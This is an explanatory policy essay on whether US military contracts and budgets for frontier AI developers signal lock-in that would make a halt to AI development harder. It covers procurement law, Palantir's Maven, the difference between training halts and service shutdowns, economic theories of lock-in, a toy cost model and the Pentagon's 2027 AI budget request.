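# Defense contracts with frontier AI developers as a sign that halting AI is getting harder

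## What would make a military AI contract a sign of lock-in?

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts, each worth up to $200 million, were for work on "agentic" systems, in which AI models carry out tasks of many steps with some independence (CDAO, 2025). One argument is that such contracts make a future halt to AI development less likely, because the more the US military relies on the leading AI companies, the less willing the US government will be to halt them.

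*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) comes closest to stating this in print. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Among the 15 ways he lists that they could lose that ability is dependence. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow. He rates dependence as difficult to reverse, but less so than progress in algorithms, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. But he offers no measure of dependence, and the military is only one of the areas he mentions. Whether a contract is a sign of lock-in depends on what a "halt" would stop and what the military would lose as a result.

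### Developers, prototypes and products in service

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the 2025 state law defines the term as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model". The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, uses the phrase more loosely. Its May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight "frontier" companies, including Nvidia, best known for its chips, and Oracle, which rents out computing power. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System is the military's main AI software for intelligence, targeting and planning, is not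 a frontier developer either. Maven uses models that other companies train, so money paid to Palantir does not necessarily reach any company that a halt would stop.

The deputy defense secretary ordered the creation of the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, in December 2021 to write data and AI strategy, remove obstacles to adoption and spread tools that had worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its programs continued unchanged. "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes," said its head, Cameron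 Stanley, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Under the prototype provisions of the United States Code (2023), a prototype project can be a proof of concept, a demonstration that something is useful in operations, or a pilot of commercial technology for defense purposes. Even a trial of an existing chatbot could qualify. If the company won its place in a competition and completes the project, the Pentagon may give it a production contract without another competition, or may let the work end there. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) described the July 2025 awards as two-year contracts for prototypes.

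Maven is an example of a product in service. Palantir signed a five-year contract for it in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Virginia Burger of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight called this as permanent a position as a Pentagon program can have. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, added that the status prompts the armed services to organize training and maintenance. These commitments make a later reversal harder, and a short trial creates few of them.

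Even so, the legal label is a poor guide to reliance, because it can come after a system is already in wide use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations, was already using Maven when Feinberg's memo became public.

### Stopping training and stopping service

Proposals to "halt" AI differ in what they would stop. A training halt stops the training of more capable models but leaves existing ones in use, while a service shutdown stops models that are already deployed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave today's models running. Its limit is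 a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models, so no developer could train a new one under the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt as a moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment, which could include models already in use.

A halt on training new AI models would affect soldiers much less than a halt on using existing ones. In late April 2026, Google put its Gemini 3.1 Pro model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026). If a training halt had begun the next day, a logistics officer could have kept using Gemini 3.1 Pro and would have lost only the prospect of a better successor.

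Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has described a fear much closer to a service shutdown. After the January 2026 US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the operation. Anthropic has called the question routine. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael wondering what would happen if the software "went down" or refused a request in the next such fight and left people at risk. Such interruptions are easy to imagine when the supplier stays involved in running the model. OpenAI, for example, describes its Pentagon deployment as cloud-only, with its cleared staff in the loop.

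Daily reliance on a model is a direct reason to oppose a service shutdown. It is a reason to oppose a training halt only if something else is also true, for instance that the military will need the next model, that a rival will train one, or that the supplier could not survive without new products. An army that depended heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro might prefer a training halt to other restrictions, because it could keep using the model. Barnett favors leaving existing models in use partly because this reduces the material losses and political opposition that restraint would cause.

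In practice, a halt to training can also stop models already in service. Barnett points out that if governments do not trust the devices that check whether chips are training models or running them, they may have to switch the chips off. If a developer had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, for instance by verifying that chips run only approved models. Safe models could stay in service, but enforcement would be much harder, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips and running it takes only a few. Barnett also warns that governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in sensitive military data centers. Classified deployments could therefore hinder a training halt even if the military did not want a better model, because they put AI hardware where foreign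 inspectors cannot go.

### Losing a supplier and losing the technology

Vendor dependence is reliance on one company's models, and it ends if another company's models can do the work. Technology dependence is reliance on frontier models, whoever supplies them.

The Pentagon was dependent on one AI vendor at the start of 2026. Anthropic was the only one of GenAI.mil's first suppliers whose models, called Claude, were also used in classified work, through a partnership with Palantir. Fortune (2026) reported in February, citing the trade publication Defense One, that removing Claude could take months. Michael later recalled that the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to depend so heavily on one supplier with no alternative. After a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon moved to bar Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and signed agreements with the eight companies named in its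 May release. Michael now called it "irresponsible" to rely on any one partner, and in the release the Pentagon promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". The agreements alone did not end the dependence. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* noted that it was unclear which of the eight already had authorization to run their products on classified networks.

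Technology dependence would look different, and it is most likely to appear in Maven. Stanley said that a user can identify a target, choose a course of action and act on it in one system (DefenseScoop, 2026). Suppose a headquarters rebuilds its staff around that sequence and reassigns the officers who used to do each step with separate tools. It could replace Claude with an OpenAI model and keep working the same way, but losing every frontier model at once would do some damage. How much is uncertain, because Maven does more than run language models. The project behind it began in 2017 with software that picks out objects in surveillance video, and that function should still work without any chatbots.

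A policy against depending on one vendor may well deepen the military's dependence on the technology, because a commander takes less risk in handing another task to a model when other suppliers are in reserve. The May 2026 agreements are then evidence against lock-in to Anthropic but possible evidence for lock-in to frontier AI. Lock-in to frontier AI matters for a general training halt, which would apply to all frontier developers and leave no substitute supplier of newer models. Dependence on one vendor matters for the narrower question of whether the government can tolerate the consequences of restricting a single company.

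### What an indicator has to do

Lock-in occurs when past commitments make stopping or reversing a course much harder than it was at the start. A locked-in government may still have every legal power to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps its authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures all make stopping easier. Two headquarters with identical contracts could therefore be locked in to very different degrees if only one still practices planning without the software.

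The definition also requires a comparison with the period before the contracts. If the Pentagon would already have found a halt intolerable in June 2025, finding it equally intolerable now is not lock-in.

Contracts indicate lock-in only if they change before the government's willingness to halt AI does, outsiders can observe them, and no other factor explains both changes. The timing is hard to establish. Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, so opposition to a halt in 2026 is weak evidence of lock-in. It would be much stronger evidence if officials who had once been open to a halt hardened against it after their own agencies came to rely on the models. Barnett concludes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return, so we should not expect contracts to mark a threshold, and they are at best a rough gauge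 of how much harder a halt is becoming.

Lock-in is also hard to observe, and it is getting harder. Contract ceilings and budget requests are often public, but the facts that determine how hard it would be to stop, such as which tasks depend on a model and whether a fallback exists, mostly are not. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the renamed CDAO's website now lists only two leadership posts, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven program.

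The hardest requirement to meet is probably the absence of a common cause, because rivalry with China could drive both the contracts and opposition to a halt. Doug Matty, who led the CDAO in July 2025, justified AI adoption by the need for "strategic advantage over our adversaries", and the May 2026 release called American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security". A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to buy AI and to reject a halt, even if no military unit ever comes to rely on the models. Contracts and opposition would then rise together without either causing the other. The contracts might still help a forecaster, but canceling them would not make a halt any easier. Rivalry need not lead to opposition, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a state's own interest favors a moratorium on superintelligence,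 meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. To separate the effects of reliance and rivalry, one would want cases in which only one of them varies, such as the same officials before and after their agency adopted the models, during a period when their view of China did not change.

### From a budget line to a refusal

The argument has five steps, and any of them can fail. The government sets money aside for AI, the Pentagon signs contracts with frontier developers, military units start using the models, their work becomes hard to do without them, and officials therefore resist a halt.

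DefenseScoop (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon's 2027 budget materials include a request for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, though Congress may grant less. Any money for Maven would go first to Palantir, and a frontier developer would receive only the part that pays for its models. A contract is also weak evidence of spending, because its ceiling limits payments but doesn't guarantee them. A company with a signed agreement may still be waiting for security clearance, or may have clearance but few users.

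Heavy use of AI is not necessarily hard to give up. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown, told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of printing briefing papers, filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. Staff who use a model for this work could go back to doing it by hand and would lose mainly time. A unit that uses one to plan strikes may find it harder to go back, and a count of users would not distinguish between the two.

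The links can also appear out of order. Maven reached every combatant command before it had its own budget line, so the military may already rely heavily on a system with a small budget, and a large budget may only confirm reliance that developed years earlier.

The step from difficulty to opposition is the least automatic. Officials who find that they cannot do without a model may fight any restriction on its maker. But they may also pay for a fallback, as Michael did when he looked for other suppliers, or accept a halt on training if the current models can keep running. The Pentagon also would not decide alone, since the president and Congress would have their own reasons to support or oppose a halt.

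## Why might military reliance lead a government to oppose a halt?

Long before frontier AI existed, economists and political scientists were asking why governments struggle to stop buying military products. Some point to the users, who would have to relearn their work. Others point to the companies and legislators who would lose money, or to leaders who fear a rival. Barnett's argument about dependence is one of the few attempts to apply such ideas to a halt in AI development, so most of their implications for AI are inferred.

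### The cost of switching

A buyer may begin with many competing bidders and end up dependent on one, as Williamson explained in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). The cause is "asset specificity", which means that an asset loses value when its owner moves it to another use or customer, as a machine tool built to make parts for a single buyer would. Once someone has invested in such an asset, switching sellers brings the buyer an extra cost, according to *fundamental transformation*, Aalto University's glossary entry on Williamson's idea.

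Skills can be specific assets too, and Williamson points out that they may develop only while a contract is running, as people learn on the job. Suppose an intelligence analyst spends a year learning which questions Claude answers reliably. Much of that knowledge is useless with another company's model, as are many of the instructions a contractor has tuned to one model. None of this exists when the Pentagon signs a contract, so its terms are little help in predicting how hard it will be to leave later.

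In weapons procurement, the military and its suppliers usually depend on each other. *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* (Smith, 2022) explains that a factory that can supply only the armed forces needs them as much as they need it. It cites Pentagon figures for 2021 showing that 90 percent of contracts, but only 52 percent of the money, went through competition. For major weapons systems, the rate was between 15 and 40 percent. The dependence looks more one-sided in frontier AI. A developer can sell nearly the same model to a bank, so it loses little if the Pentagon leaves, while the Pentagon may have reorganized its work around that model.

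The buyer can limit this problem. Williamson treats specificity as partly a design choice, because the parties can make a product more standard if they accept some loss of performance. The architecture that the Pentagon promised in May 2026 to prevent vendor lock-in is an attempt to do this. It would let a headquarters replace one model with another, though the headquarters might lose features that only one company offers.

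Switching costs might therefore lead officials to resist losing a particular vendor. They might also lead officials to resist a service shutdown, since a headquarters that lost every model would have to relearn its older methods. Smith observes that armed forces often introduce technologies before they know how to use them, then spend a long time learning and reorganizing. A service shutdown would waste that effort, whereas a training halt would preserve it and might even protect the analyst's skills, since she would no longer have to learn a new model every few months.

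### Technologies that improve with use

Another explanation is that some technologies improve as more people adopt them. Users find faults, engineers fix them, and the improved product attracts more users. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that such a market can settle on an inferior technology because of small accidents early on. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), contains a simple version of the model. Two kinds of buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind prefers A and the other prefers B, but each purchase makes the chosen technology more attractive to all later buyers.

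Suppose, for illustration, that the second group prefers B by 10 points and that each purchase adds one point to a technology's value. If chance gives A a lead of more than 10 buyers, the second group switches to A. From then on everyone buys A, so its lead keeps growing. To revive B, a government would have to pay buyers enough to close the whole gap, which is why Arthur doubts that ordinary taxes and subsidies can undo lock-in.

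Compatibility can have the same effect. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbors. Similarly, a US command gains from using Maven if the commands it works with already use it.

The closest military precedent is nuclear power. Light-water reactors came to dominate the market even though specialists considered other designs better. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time other designs were ready for civilian use, light water was too established to displace. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) adds that the winning design blocked safer and cheaper alternatives. Early Pentagon spending on AI could have a similar effect if it entrenched today's general-purpose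 models before developers had worked out a safer kind.

That would be a serious consequence, but it differs from being unable to stop. Arthur's buyers must choose one of two technologies because their old equipment is wearing out and they cannot manage without a replacement. A country can be locked in to one reactor design and still give up nuclear power, as Germany did when it closed its last three reactors, all light-water designs, in April 2023.

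The 1983 model also weakens the argument that the military would oppose a training halt. In it, each buyer keeps the version available at the time of purchase, and later improvements do not change its value, so existing users would lose nothing if improvement stopped. They would have a reason to oppose a halt only if they had bought the product partly for its successors. That may well be true of the Pentagon, but its resistance would then come from what officials expect of future AI models, not from their use of current ones.

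### Keeping the companies in business

In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), the political scientist James Kurth identified a "follow-on imperative", under which the government gives a company a new large weapons contract as the old one runs out, to keep its production line running. He also identified a "bail-out imperative" to support producers.

The Aerospace Industries Association, the contractors' trade group, justified such contracts in *Unseen Cost* (2009) by warning that a cut can eliminate a capability in weeks and that re-creating it takes years. Its members stood to gain from this advice, but the Department of Defense (2011) took a similar view, telling Congress that a financially successful defense industry was in the national interest. Officials who take that view of a single company are treating it as a national champion, a domestic firm that a government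 protects because it sees the firm's success as a national interest.

A frontier developer's closest equivalent to a production line is the researchers and computing clusters that produce its next model. A training halt would leave both idle, and the researchers might find other careers. Unlike switching costs, the follow-on imperative therefore gives officials a reason to oppose a training halt even if every deployed model keeps running.

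The weakness in the comparison with Kurth's producers is that they depended on the government for their survival, while Google does not. Google can train another model without its prototype contract, which is worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI also have large civilian markets. Developers could become more dependent on the government if those markets disappointed investors. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026) reports growing doubts about spending on AI infrastructure and fears of a bubble. If a crash left a developer short of money, officials might rescue it to protect military supply, and would then have a direct stake in its future products.

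Contractors also have allies in the Pentagon and Congress, and this three-way alliance is known as the "iron triangle." *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (Adams, 1981) described it in a study of how eight leading contractors, including Boeing and Northrop, influenced government. The American Prospect (2001) blamed the triangle for resisting even modest efforts to move resources from defense to civilian use after the Cold War. Opponents of such a move were well organized, while the people who would have gained most from it had scattered interests and took no part in the debate.

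A halt to AI would be at a political disadvantage because its safety benefits would be spread over everyone, including people abroad who cannot vote in US elections, while the losses would fall on a few companies with money and access to officials. A Lawfare essay written during the Biden administration applied the related idea of a military-industrial complex to frontier AI, but it dealt with threats to civil liberties.

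Smith describes how such an alliance can form without any plotting. Politicians want to announce a project, the military wants the weapon, civil servants need to spend their budgets, and companies want the work. All of them have reason to understate the project's cost and difficulty, and they hope it will be hard to cancel once it is in the budget. Most troubled projects eventually enter service.

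Members of Congress probably have less electoral reason to protect AI contracts than aircraft contracts. A fighter jet's parts suppliers employ voters in many states. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and the data centers they use elsewhere need few staff once construction ends.

Even the old iron triangle of Congress, the Pentagon and arms contractors could not always keep weapons orders up. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) recounts a dinner at which Pentagon leaders told contractors that the Cold War was over, that budgets would fall quickly and that the department could not sustain every company. The paper disputes the usual account of how this damaged the industry, but US arms production did fall sharply in the 1990s, and several large companies disappeared through mergers. Price also limits purchases in normal times. *How Elastic is the Government's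 Demand for Weapons* estimated that when a weapon's cost rose by 10 percent, the government bought about 5.5 percent less of it.

Kurth himself thought that producers' interests could explain only part of the pattern. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984), he tested several theories against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. His economic theory accounted for many of them, but not for the decision to build missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which strategy and bureaucratic politics explained better. Contractors may have more influence over who gets the work than over whether the country wants the weapon.

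### Fear of a rival's progress

Commentators on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic have stressed the rivalry with China. A Fox News commentary argued that China treats AI as national infrastructure, and that strategic competition continues while Americans argue over contract language. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* likewise contrasts the dispute with a Chinese system in which companies align with the state instead of negotiating with it. An official who accepts this picture will think that a US training halt would help China.

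Military reliance could strengthen a government's fear of falling behind its rivals. An army that plans its operations with AI gains more from each improvement than one that uses it to format briefing papers, and it has more to lose if an enemy's models are better. Reliance may also change who makes the decision. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean the movement of AI, or of decisions about it, from civilian and commercial circles into national security. As that happens, people whose job is to guard against rivals gain influence over whether to halt.

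Yet the lead they want to protect may not last. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can extract much of what they want from publicly released models without breaking into Pentagon systems. They do this through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Elbaum is right, staying ahead is worth less than it seems, because each advance soon helps the rival too. A US training halt would also slow any rival that depends on copying US models, but one that can make its own advances could continue and eventually overtake the United States.

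The spread of AI could make rivals harder to restrain. Chatham House expects that investment might shift from frontier models toward open-source models, which anyone can download, and other systems that are cheaper to run. A military could use these instead if it lost its frontier suppliers. But Chatham House also warns that states may build separate "sovereign" systems for national security. Each such state would be another government that had to agree to a halt, and another place where training could continue.

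### Why a military might accept limits

A government that buys a lot from a company can make demands of it. Smith notes that a government is usually the only domestic buyer of major weapons, a position economists call monopsony. It may also pay for the research, control exports and own the supplier. A government with that much power could require safety tests before it buys, and it could restrict one company with little risk if others wanted the business.

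The Pentagon has limited power over AI developers because it buys access to their models but does not control training or testing. A commentator in Fortune complained in April 2026 that this gave a few companies an effective veto over military uses. The Pentagon can still bargain over terms by making its eight suppliers compete, but it has much less influence over whether any of them trains another model, since none needs its permission or money to do so. Even with more influence, it could push for better models sooner instead of restraint.

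Armed forces also need equipment that behaves predictably. A staff that has rehearsed an operation with one version of a model has good reason not to switch versions before carrying it out. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argued that the government must be able to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep operating if its relationship with the vendor fails. The commentary was concerned with control over suppliers, but the same powers would make a training halt easier for a military to accept, because one that could run a frozen model without its maker would keep its current abilities for as long as it had the chips.

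It is less clear how far this desire for reliability extends. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the usual checks on a bad product are weaker in the military, where much of the harm falls on other people and secrecy is the default. Commanders will notice if a model endangers their own troops. They have less incentive to notice if it misidentifies civilians abroad, and they may not consider risks to humanity as a whole at all. Wanting reliable systems would then lead the military to support testing and frozen model versions, but not necessarily a halt.

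Finally, a government could stop depending on private developers by running models itself. Williamson's theory predicts such a move. If two parties depend heavily on each other and cannot write a contract that covers every dispute, a serious disturbance may end their cooperation, so common ownership becomes more attractive. Researchers had tested the theory more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly supportive results, though it was first developed to explain when companies make their own components. According to CEPA, the Pentagon once built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production.

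A government might also take over because it believes the warnings about AI. The AI companies that compared their technology to nuclear weapons hoped to be its trusted guardians, according to Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026). They did not expect a government to agree about the danger but reject them in that role. Such a government could allow or order a halt to private training without giving up military AI. But if it kept training larger models in its own facilities, it would breach a ban like the one Scher and colleagues proposed.

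Taking over a developer would also be difficult. The blogger jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, accepts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that a determined state can rewrite the law, but warns that these companies "are not steel foundries". Williamson gives a general reason for caution. A new owner may promise to leave a company alone except when intervention would help, but nobody can enforce that promise, and the staff lose some of their incentive to perform. The government might therefore get the buildings and the models but lose much of the ability to make new models. That loss would hardly matter during a training halt, because the government would only have to keep existing models running.

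### An illustration with numbers

A simple model can combine the main arguments. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Officials oppose a halt when

a(1 − s)L + (1 − q)g > b

Here *a* is the share of military tasks that rely on frontier models, *s* is the share of those tasks that permitted substitutes can take over, and *L* is the loss if all military tasks stopped. The variable *g* is the value of further progress over rivals, *q* is the chance that the rivals halt too, and *b* is the safety benefit that officials see in the restriction. The left side adds the harm from interrupted work to the harm from lost progress.

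Suppose that a fifth of tasks rely on frontier models (a = 0.2), that losing all tasks would do 100 points of harm (L = 100), that progress is worth 15 points (g = 15), and that officials value the safety benefit at 10 points (b = 10).

| Restriction | Interrupted work | Lost progress | Total | Do officials oppose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one vendor; others take over 90 percent of its tasks | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
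| Service shutdown with no substitutes | 20 | Not counted | At least 20 | Yes |
| Training halt; rivals continue (q = 0) | 0 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Training halt; rivals probably stop (q = 0.8) | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |

The vendor ban doesn't slow progress because the other developers keep improving their models. The military loses little from interrupted work even if the banned company had been handling every task, as the table assumes. In a training halt, the existing models continue to do all of their tasks, so *s* is in effect 1 and there is no loss from interrupted work.

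Reliance matters most when a halt shuts down services. If staff could do half the affected tasks by hand, the harm from interrupted work would fall to 10 points, and if no progress were lost, officials would be indifferent between supporting and opposing the shutdown. They would switch from opposing a training halt to supporting it if the chance that rivals also stop rose above one in three.

If reliance doubles, raising *a* to 0.4, the loss from a service shutdown also doubles, to at least 40 points. The loss from a training halt stays at 15 points if rivals continue and 3 if they probably stop. Contracts and deployments mainly provide evidence about *a* and *s*. Resistance to a training halt depends on *g* and *q*, and user counts and contract ceilings provide little evidence about either.

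The safety benefit would differ between rows. Banning one vendor would improve safety much less than a general halt would, so officials might reject the ban even at a loss of 2 points. A US training halt would also improve safety less if rivals continued, which gives officials another reason to care about *q*. The formula also leaves out the iron triangle. Money that companies and legislators stand to lose would add to the left side, regardless of how the restriction affected military work.

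Its most questionable assumption is that reliance and the value of progress are independent. If an army that uses AI for more of its work also gains more from better models, then *g* rises with *a*. Suppose that doubling reliance raised *g* from 15 to 20 points. Officials would then accept a training halt only if the chance that rivals also stopped was above one half, instead of one third. Deployments would therefore make a training halt harder, but only to the extent that they increased the military's need for the next model.

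## How much does the Pentagon budget for AI, and how much reaches frontier developers?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for drones and AI in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on October 1. By early December Congress had provided none of it. Full funding would go mostly to drone makers, builders and chip suppliers. The request has no separate line for buying frontier models, so we can only estimate how much might reach the companies that train them.

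### From request to payment

A budget request is only the president's proposal, and Congress normally acts on it by passing two kinds of law. The yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) permits programs and sets rules for them but does not fund them. An appropriations act gives the Pentagon legal authority to commit funds. When officials sign a contract, they create an obligation, which is a legal duty to pay. The Pentagon then pays as the company delivers, sometimes years later.

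Suppose the Pentagon requests $100 million for AI servers. Congress might authorize all of it but appropriate only $60 million. By the end of the year, officials might have signed contracts for $40 million and paid $10 million. A journalist could describe any of these sums as what the Pentagon "spends" on AI, though only the $10 million has reached a company. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) shows how easy the steps are to confuse, since it reported on a vote for the NDAA, which could not have released the money by itself.

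The $102.5 billion was instead to come as mandatory funding through a reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. At a briefing covered in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said the Pentagon had put many high priorities in the mandatory request, partly because it would have more freedom over when to obligate the money. He added that some items were one-time increases and others involved technology that was changing quickly. These reasons suggest that officials badly wanted the programs but had not decided what to buy or whether to keep funding them at that level.

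The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes funding defense through reconciliation. When Congress misses its deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that extends regular funding but does not cover programs funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon has also been slow to use reconciliation money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's funds.

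A budget request can still show what officials hope to achieve. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which contains the AI request, also requests $17.1 billion for a fund to build Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system. It says the fund is meant to "create irreversible momentum" and lock in progress, while the stated aim for AI infrastructure is "enduring strategic advantage". So the Pentagon does sometimes use a large budget to make a program hard to stop, although this works only if Congress provides the money.

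### What the 2026 budget paid for

For 2026, officials sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones, and another $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The larger figure is a poor measure of demand for frontier models because drones that use AI to navigate or recognize targets can do so with small, specialized software.

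Congress appropriates money by account, such as procurement or research, rather than for autonomy as a whole, so there is no single enacted figure to compare with the $13.4 billion. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over a Biden-era effort to buy thousands of cheap drones, received $225.9 million. Sovereign AI Infrastructure, the computing program that dominates the AI part of the 2027 request, received no procurement funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

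### What the Pentagon requested for 2027

The Department of War calls the $102.5 billion category "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" and divides it into four parts.

| Part of the request | Amount ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Drones, defenses against them, logistics, training and control software |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centers, chips and other computing capacity |
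| AI-Enabled Deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| AI pace-setting projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |
| Total | 102.5 | |

Of the drone budget, $16.9 billion would go to buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defending against enemy drones, $13.5 billion to logistics, and $4.3 billion to people, exercises and upkeep. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for the software and interfaces that let drones work together. A frontier developer might win some of this software work, but it has no obvious role in most of the rest.

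News coverage often cites the $54.6 billion request for DAWG, which consists of the $53.6 billion in the table and $1 billion in the regular budget. Adding the full $54.6 billion to $102.5 billion would count the $53.6 billion for drones twice, so the correct total is $103.5 billion. If Congress approved the request, DAWG's budget would grow to about 240 times its 2026 level, although Hurst said that the armed services would carry out many of the programs.

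Total requested spending on drones grew less sharply. The 2027 request is four times the $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems in 2026, but it also covers defenses against drones. When those defenses are counted in both years, the 2027 request is about three times as large. This comparison is still rough, because officials sought another $21 billion for 2027 for a mix of munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced aircraft.

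Coverage of the computing request has the opposite problem, because one widely visible figure is less than a tenth of the total. Defence Blog reported a request of $4.2 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. That is correct for the one procurement line that carries the program's name. An attachment to the Department of War document shows that the program has two other sources:

- $29.5 billion on a general equipment line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense
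- $12.3 billion in the operations budget of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks

These amounts and the $4.2 billion for the same agency's equipment add up to the $46.0 billion. A search of the procurement tables for the program's name would find only the smallest of the three.

Officials call the $29.5 billion portion the "AI Arsenal". It would pay for secure data centers at several sites, supercomputers, and an initial fleet of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon wants to replace scattered GPU clusters with a centralized system. The plan for the whole $46.0 billion also includes regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some beside combatant commands, and containers of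 computing equipment for use in the field.

The government would own less of this than the word "sovereign" suggests. The Department of War describes a "hybrid" system that would include some capacity owned and run by contractors, but it doesn't say how much of the money would go to that capacity. Defence Blog, by contrast, interprets "sovereign" as computing that the government owns and controls outright.

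### What Congress had done by December 2026

The reconciliation bill that was supposed to provide all $102.5 billion has little chance of passing at close to its original size. The Pentagon sought $350 billion in the bill. In July, House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for defense (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The House adopted the budget resolution by two votes, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterms. If Congress had passed $60 billion and divided it in the same proportions as the request, AI infrastructure would have received about $8 billion.

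On November 12, President Trump called on Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the Pentagon's full budget request as a long shot and reported that some Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller one. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He thought a smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall in the defense budget from operations in Venezuela and Iran, which would leave little for new data centers.

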